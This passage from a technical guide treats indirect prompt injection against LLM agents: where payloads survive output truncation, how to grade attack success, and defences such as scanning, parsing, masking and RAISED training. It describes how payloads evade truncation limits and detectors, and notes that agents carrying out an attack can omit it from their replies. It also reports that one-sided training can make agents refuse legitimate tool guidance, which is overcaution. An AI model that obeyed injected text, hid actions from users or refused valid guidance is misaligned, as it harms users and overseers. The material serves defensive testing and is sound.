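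These overall rates depend heavily on which attacks the test included. DeepSeek Chat followed none of 24 payloads in stored memory records but all 8 in live tool results. The figure for GPT-4o-mini is also uncertain, because Wang's counts for the four main scenarios add up to 28 successes in 56 runs, or 50%. The paper reports full exposure in 764 attacked runs, but 256 of those runs were clean controls.

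In a later version of the paper, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a pilot with poisoned PDFs in which GPT-5-mini never called the tool that opens the file. The attack success rate was 0%, but the model also completed none of the tasks, so Wang and Zhang excluded these results from further analysis.

For a harness that truncates output, these four stages need one more between "exposed" and "persisted", because a canary can be in a tool result and never reach the model. The developer has to search the saved prompts as well as the tool results, and record the first prompt that contains the payload. If the agent first reads the payload from a stored file at step 20, a developer who logged only the first view of the tool result would classify the run as "not shown".

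After compaction, the developer should read the summary as well as search it for the canary, because a summary could repeat the attacker's request without the token or quote the token in a warning about the attack. In the PDF pilot, GPT-4o-mini relayed the canary in every run but never executed the visible payload from memory it had written itself. When DeepSeek Chat had written the memory, GPT-4o-mini executed the payload every time. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek copied the instruction while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it, but each result comes from only three runs.

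Some payloads fail to reach the agent for reasons other than truncation. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) repeated the planned read calls for each test and checked that a unique marker appeared in a tool response. The marker appeared in only 51 of 63 tests, because the tools in the other 12 did not return the field that held the payload. With those 12 included, an agent that followed every payload it received would have had an attack success rate of 81%.

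Ying and colleagues also recorded whether the payload reached the model separately from whether it had an effect. Their rule-based grader found that in 21.6% of runs, the payload reached the model but had no effect that met the criteria for full or partial success. The agent explicitly refused in another 68.4%. Runs that stop early also need their own category, since the agent might have followed the payload later. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) labels them "incomplete" instead of counting them as resistance.

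### Grading the result

An attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool call that the injected text requested, whatever its reply to the user contains. The agent can leave a successful attack out of its reply, as happened in the experiments on covert attacks, or mention a payload that it refused to follow. Nguyen and colleagues told their LLM judge not to count noticing or quoting injected text as a compromise.

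The measured attack success rate can also depend on how success is defined. AgentDojo's check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful if, after seeing the payload, the agent makes any state-changing call that contains an attacker's identifier, such as an account number. This definition also covers partial compliance, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. In the cases where it could be applied, it included every success that AgentDojo's check found. If the identifier also appears in the user's request, a call containing it could serve either the user or the attacker, so a unique code is a better choice in a new test.

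Nguyen and colleagues graded each run twice, once with a program that examined the environment before the container shut down and once with an LLM judge that read the record of the agent's actions. The average attack success rate across 19 models was 15.4% with the program and 19.6% with the judge. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the two kinds of grader differed little on full success (5.6% and 5.3%), but the LLM judge found partial compliance in 7.3% of runs and the program in 2.0%. A developer should read the runs on which the graders disagree, because the program may have missed an action with unexpected arguments, or the judge may have counted an action that never happened.

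A grader may also see only part of the text it is supposed to assess. In the study of covert attacks, Lee and colleagues gave their LLM judge at most the first 4,000 characters of the agent's reply. If an agent disclosed the attack only after that point, the judge would have labelled the attack covert. This would not affect the overall attack success rate, which came from AgentDojo's check of the agent's actions. Few replies may be that long, but an agent that lists everything it did could mention an unexpected action near the end.

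The judge in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) receives the conversation without the attacker's payload and scores only the agent's final turn, including its tool calls. Leaving out the payload should prevent it from influencing the judge. But such a judge could miss an attack that the agent carries out in an earlier turn before returning to the user's task.

The marker test also works for graders. The developer can add an obvious violation to the end of a very long record and check that the grader reports it. If the grader misses the violation there but finds it in a short record, the long record may have been truncated before the grader read it.

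### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent follows the payload in none of 20 runs. If its true rate of following this payload is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that a one-sided 95% bound still allows:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the true rate could still be about 14%, or one run in seven. The next table gives the bound for other numbers of runs with no successes.

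| Runs without a success | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Only runs in which the model received the payload count towards a bound on how often it obeys the payload. If truncation removed the payload in 13 of the 20 runs, the rate could be up to 35%, based on the remaining 7. The 14% bound would still apply to the system as a whole, but only with the same harness, truncation limits and mix of payload positions.

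A two-sided interval gives a slightly higher upper limit. Rashidi uses the Wilson method and reports an interval from 0% to 16.1% for no successful attacks in 20 runs. The result also covers only payloads like those in the test, and running the same prompt 20 times does not show how the agent would respond to other wordings.

Comparing success rates between two conditions usually takes more runs than bounding the rate in one. Rashidi calculated that an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 25% and 60% would require about 28 runs per condition. The same formula gives 197 runs per condition for success rates of 10% and 20%.

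A paired design can reduce this number. Each pair uses the same log, payload and user request, once with the full output and once with the truncated one. Only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about truncation. Suppose a developer runs 40 pairs, and the attack succeeds only with truncation in six of them and only without it in one. If truncation made no difference, a split at least this uneven among seven pairs would occur 12.5% of the time. The developer would need more pairs before attributing the difference to the truncation rule.

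With 35 attack conditions, a few are likely to look unusual by chance. The developer should choose the most important comparisons before the test and repeat any surprising result with new runs. *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, for example, lists four claims, with criteria for judging them, that its researchers wrote down before the experiments, and marks later analyses as exploratory.

### What existing benchmarks cover

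AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. It measures both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds, but Wang and Zhang point out that it does not break down the result by stage. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases and reports a single outcome. According to Rashidi, it places the payload only in the first tool result.

Nguyen and colleagues describe InjecAgent's tool calls as simulated and limited to one step. If a simulated result goes straight to the model, it bypasses the developer's own harness, so a good score doesn't show where that harness truncates tool output. AgentDojo's environments are more interactive, but testing a model in AgentDojo's own agent loop has the same limitation.

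INFUSE comes closer to the tests described here. It runs agents in a real command-line environment, plants payloads in places such as files and terminal output, and can put a payload before, after or within the existing text. It also records the type of each observation's source. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with five other benchmarks on six properties, which include realistic environments and long tasks but not how a harness shortens output.

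A developer can adapt a case from any of these benchmarks by adding ordinary text to its tool output until it exceeds the harness's limit. They should run the agent in their own harness, with the padding before the payload in some runs and after it in others. The benchmark's existing check can then grade the agent's action, and the saved prompts show whether the payload reached the model.

The marker test can also show whether a general testing tool, such as garak, Promptfoo, PyRIT or DeepTeam, suits this purpose in a given setup. The developer connects the tool to the complete agent, puts a payload in the middle of an output that the harness will truncate, and compares the tool's verdict with the saved prompt. If the tool reports that the agent resisted an attack it never received, the developer needs to add a separate "not shown" result before using the tool to compare truncation limits.

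## Ways to present tool output more safely

If tests show that payloads reach the model and that the model follows them, the developer can change what the model receives or the model itself. The simplest change is to lower the limit on tool output. *SAFE-M-23* (2025) recommends such limits as a defence against prompt injection, with different thresholds for different types of data and levels of tool privilege. It rates the defence as moderately effective and easy to implement. *SAFE-M-23* is part of *SAF-MCP*, a catalogue of attacks on MCP systems and ways to prevent them, maintained by a special interest group of the Open Source Security Foundation.

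### Truncation as a defence

The argument in *SAFE-M-23* is that some attacks use large volumes of text to hide malicious instructions, so a shorter output leaves fewer places to hide them. This holds when the attacker can't choose where the payload goes. In the earlier example of a 100,000-character output cut to 10,000, about 9.6% of payloads at random offsets survive whole, while one at the very end always does. If a share q of payloads sit where they will survive and the rest are at random offsets, the share that reaches the model whole is:

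q + (1 − q) × 0.096

When q is one half, 55% of payloads get through. The real value of q is unknown, but it is probably low for web pages aimed at many different agents and high for a package that targets one harness whose code is public.

In the experiments on length, undefended models followed payloads about as often in short texts as in long ones, but some defences worked much better on short texts. Truncating tool output before scanning it may therefore be more useful than truncation alone.

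Split instructions are an exception because they failed without filler. The shortest filler tested was 2,000 tokens, so a limit well below that might stop them within a single output, but an attacker can spread the fragments over several outputs.

A lower limit also hides more evidence, such as line 500 of the build log. A rating of "medium" seems fair for payloads written without the harness in mind, but too generous for an attacker who can write the last line. Separate limits for each tool reduce the loss of evidence. An operator could allow 40,000 characters from the company's own database and 4,000 from a stranger's web page. For this to work, the operator has to set the limit, not the tool's developer, as Claude Code's MCP setting allows.

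### Scanning before and after the cut

A scanner can run before the harness truncates the output, afterward, or when the model later reads the stored file. No published experiment appears to compare these three options. The build log can illustrate the difference. It has 60,000 characters, the truncated view has 12,000, and line 503 contains a payload. Suppose the scanner works on segments of 3,000 characters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that its errors are independent.

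| When the scanner runs | Text it checks | False alarms on a clean log | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | The whole log, 20 segments | 18% | Text that only looks like an instruction after the cut |
| After the cut | The view, 4 segments | 4% | The payload on line 503, which is in the stored file |
| When the model reads 200 stored lines | Those lines, 4 segments | 4% for each read | An instruction split between two reads |

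Scanning the whole log takes five times as much work as scanning the view, and some alarms will be about text the model would never have read. If the harness blocks the entire output after an alarm, the agent loses a usable log. It is better to keep a separate record of which lines the scanner flagged and withhold only those lines from later reads. The full scan also has the most context. In the earlier phishing report, it would cover both the quoted messages and the sentence explaining them.

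Scanning tool output after truncation takes little compute and checks exactly what the model will receive. This matters because truncation can bring distant lines close together. The last line of the head and the first line of the tail were 800 lines apart in the log, but only an elision notice separates them in the truncated view.

The third scan delays every read and rechecks lines when reads overlap. It has to run wherever the harness adds a tool result to the prompt, because the agent can open a stored file with a shell command as well as with the reading tool. As before, the harness should record the log's original source with the file.

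Some scanners can miss injections in short excerpts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style and skips inputs below a minimum length. An attack that exploited this minimum reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0%. A truncated view or a single search match could fall below the minimum even if the attacker didn't plan it. Together, this detector and the others in the same package caught all 20 of the adapted attacks.

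Running the same scanner three times won't help much with payloads it doesn't recognise. The package's pattern-matching rules found about 92% of payloads that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones. On 50 new business documents, the rules and two other detectors together found 22 of the 30 planted payloads. Judging by the published scores, they also wrongly flagged two of the 20 clean documents.

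Some software cleans tool output before any scanning or truncation. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes an MCP server that processes every string in a tool result before sending it. The server first removes invisible and control characters, and it also addresses raw HTML and fake code fences (the marks around a block of code). Similar cleaning would have disabled the control codes in jqwik's output and let people see the hidden sentence, but the model would still have received it.

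### Extracting only the fields a task needs

Parsing keeps only the data the agent asked for, whereas truncation keeps text by position and a scanner removes text that looks malicious. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) starts from the fact that tools usually return more than the agent needs. For example, an agent that wants an email address may call a contact tool that also returns a phone number, a description and comments, any of which could contain a payload.

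When an agent decides to call a tool, one method prompts a model to specify what data to expect, its format and the limits on its values. An age, for example, should be a number from 0 to 120. After the tool runs, the model uses these specifications to extract the smallest set of data the agent needs for its next step, and the agent receives only that data.

This can't remove a payload from free text. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the agent needs the whole body, which includes anything an attacker wrote there. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a second module that gives the text to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the part that triggered the call.

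They tested both modules on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the success rate of the strongest of three attack types.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, parsing only | Tasks completed, both modules | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 55% | 48% | 26% | 0.5% |
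| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 38% | 29% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 64% | 45% | 30% | 0.1% |

The two modules together almost eliminated successful attacks, but Qwen3-32B completed nearly 50% fewer tasks. The check for tool calls accounts for much of this drop. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed information the task needed. Giving the parser the full conversation helped Qwen3-32B, which then completed 72% of tasks with parsing alone. The same change reduced the share of tasks Llama completed from 38% to 26%.

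With both modules, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more tasks under attack (47%) than without an attack (45%). Yu and colleagues attribute such increases to the defence. But the percentages come from 949 runs with an attack and 97 without, so the two results may also weight the same tasks differently.

False data can pass through the parser if it has the right format. In Yu and colleagues' example, an agent looks up Doctor John's email address to send him a payment and finds the attacker's address instead. The address is valid, and the agent calls no unexpected tool. AgentDojo mostly tests for unauthorised actions, so the low attack success rates don't cover this case. The three attacks also used fixed text. An attacker who knew about the parser could write a payload aimed at it, because the parser has to read the untrusted text.

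For the build log, the parser should run before truncation. If the agent asks for the number of completed tests, a parser that reads the whole log can return zero, but one that reads only the first and last 100 lines can't find the answer. The result also depends on the request, because an agent that asks only whether the build succeeded will still receive "success" even if no tests were completed.

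### Placeholders and typed answers

Masking keeps untrusted text away from the main model entirely. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for agents that browse websites. The site's owner labels the parts of a page they can't vouch for, such as comments and reviews, and software replaces each one with a placeholder before the agent sees the page. The placeholder contains an identifier, such as `merchant-name:3`, and none of the hidden text.

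If the agent needs information from a hidden part of the output, it sends the part's identifier, a question and a return type to a separate, quarantined model, which reads the text. The answer must be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date or one option from a list. Software checks the type and passes only the answer to the main model, without the quarantined model's reasoning. A payload can still make the answer wrong, but it can't pass its own sentences to the main model.

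The agent may query each hidden part at most five times per task, and a list of options may contain at most ten. These limits make it hard for the agent to reconstruct the text by guessing repeatedly, since five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities.

Nikolić and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. Half of the tasks required hidden information. In one of these tasks, the agent had to find an email about lunch and reply with a time. Masking did not reduce the share of tasks completed in either half. It multiplied the median cost by 1.05 to 1.84, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to process.

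In a separate test on GitLab, strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never with masking. When the element containing the payload was left unmasked, 6% succeeded, so the guarantee depends on complete labels. For sites without labels, a model inferred them from the page's structure, with all text removed. It missed none of the hand-labelled groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

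Free text is again difficult to handle. Four of the 41 types of GitLab task needed text such as a contributor's name or email address, which the agent could not obtain as a number or a choice. After the agent declared such a task unsolvable, the system let the quarantined model return text only if the user approved it after seeing the question, the source text and the proposed answer. With this option, the agent completed as many tasks as it had without a defence.

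The protection then depends on the user noticing a malicious answer, which nobody did with the READMEs in Kao and colleagues' study. A single name or address should be easier to check than a README, but a long summary might not be.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu et al., 2026) avoids the need for approval when the agent only has to copy text. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. Before anything reads the review, the agent writes a short program that fixes the action and the destination. The review then fills one slot in that program, and the main model never receives it. If the review contains an instruction to change the product's title, the program copies that instruction into the description with the rest of the text.

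Without attacks, this system completed an average of 53.55% of 400 web tasks across three current models, compared with 55.12% for an agent that saw everything. An earlier design that wrote one program for the whole task in advance completed 13.17%. The copied review remains untrusted, so another agent that later reads the product page without masking could still follow an instruction in the review.

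Typed answers don't prevent an attacker from choosing the agent's target. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a repository called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the repository names, so it asks whether each one is "dotfiles" and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's repository produces a false yes first, the agent invites Marko to that repository instead. If the real repository is also on the list, the agent would expose this attack by checking every repository and treating a second yes as a warning.

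A build log does not label which package wrote each line, so a harness would have to mask the whole log. The main agent could then query the quarantined model for the number of tests that ran. The quarantined model needs the full log to answer correctly, so this is another case where the harness should not truncate the output before passing it on.

### Training the model to ignore the payload

A model that resists injections could receive the full text without these restrictions. Training can teach a model some resistance, but it can also make the model unwilling to follow any guidance in tool output, as with the agent that stopped during a password change. Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to one-sided training, which consistently penalises the model for following injected instructions and gives it much less practice in following legitimate ones.

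The RAISED method uses a frozen copy of the model that needs protection to write small simulated environments, each with working tools, a user's request and a program that checks whether the task succeeded. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow guidance from a tool, such as a necessary next step or a way to recover from an error. The frozen copy solves the tasks, then writes payloads for some of the tool outputs without access to the user's request.

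A second copy learns to act as the frozen copy did before the payloads were there. At each token i of the frozen copy's solution, training reduces the difference between two probability distributions over the next token:

loss = Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution given the clean history, and pᵢ is the second copy's distribution given either the clean history or one that contains a payload. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the frozen copy would look up a code because a web page requires it, the second copy learns to do the same whether or not the page also contains a payload.

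The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B. SecAlign++ is an earlier training method, and PromptGuard 2 is a filter. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which the text around a payload may contain instructions the agent has to follow.

| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
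| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The two training methods gave similar protection, but SecAlign++ reduced the number of tasks the agent completed on AgentDyn by about a quarter. During attacks on AgentDojo, the model completed 80.5% of tasks with RAISED, 64.0% without a defence and 42.9% with PromptGuard 2. RAISED also reduced attack success on Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model, from 5.8% to 0.9%. However, it lowered the score of Nemotron, another open-weight model, from 46.2 to 42.7 on one test of ordinary tool use.

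RAISED handles free text better than parsing or masking, because the model receives all of the text and can summarise or quote it normally. However, it does not guarantee protection, and Dhouib and colleagues tested it only against fixed attacks. It also requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a commercial model have to rely on the provider to apply it.

The training also doesn't help with missing evidence, because it aims to reproduce what the original model would do without a payload. If the original model would publish an untested package because truncation removed line 500, the trained model can be expected to do the same.

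### An attachment with and without a preview

Suppose a supplier emails a 200,000-character contract, and the user asks the agent to save it in the right folder and find its renewal date. The contract is too long for the prompt, so the harness stores it.

Many harnesses would return a handle with a preview. TrueFoundry's *large tool call handling*, documentation for a commercial agent platform, shows a result saved to disk this way and points out that an agent can't always avoid large results by asking for less. For instance, a request for one proposed code change can return a very long description, normally written by the person who proposed the change.

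The harness could instead return a handle with a random identifier, the attachment's size and the sender's address, but none of the attachment's content. The handle would also omit the file name, because the sender chose it. The comparison below assumes that the preview includes the file name and the first 4,000 characters. It also assumes that the agent with the preview reads the file itself, while the agent with the handle can put typed questions to a quarantined model.

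| | Handle without content | Handle with a preview |
|---|---|---|
| Saving or forwarding the file | Possible with the identifier | Possible with the identifier |
| Choosing a folder | The quarantined model picks one from a list | The agent can usually tell from the title |
| Finding the renewal date | The quarantined model returns a date | The agent reads further unless the date is near the beginning |
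| Summarising the contract | Requires free text, and so the user's approval | The agent reads the file |
| Attacker's text in the first prompt | None | The file name and up to 4,000 characters |
| What a successful payload can do | Change the folder or the date | Cause any action that the agent's tools and permissions allow |

The supplier writes the whole attachment, so it can put a payload at the beginning, where it is certain to appear in the preview. In the earlier formula for exposure, s + (1 − s) × r, s is then 1, and the agent is exposed whether or not it opens the file. With an empty handle, s is 0 and the exposure is r, the chance that the main model later reads the payload. If only the quarantined model can open the file, r is also 0.

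Giving the main model a file handle with no preview can increase exposure if the model can open the file. Suppose one line at a random position in the build log contains a payload, and a preview shows the first 66 lines. If the agent then reads the whole log in 30% of runs, it sees the payload in about 35% of runs. Without a preview, the agent knows less about the log and might read all of it in 60% of runs, which would raise the exposure to 60%. These reading rates are invented for the example.

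A false renewal date can still cause trouble much later if compaction keeps it in the summary as a fact but drops its source. Compaction could also drop a user's rule never to renew a contract without asking, so that rule would need its own protection, such as Constraint Pinning.
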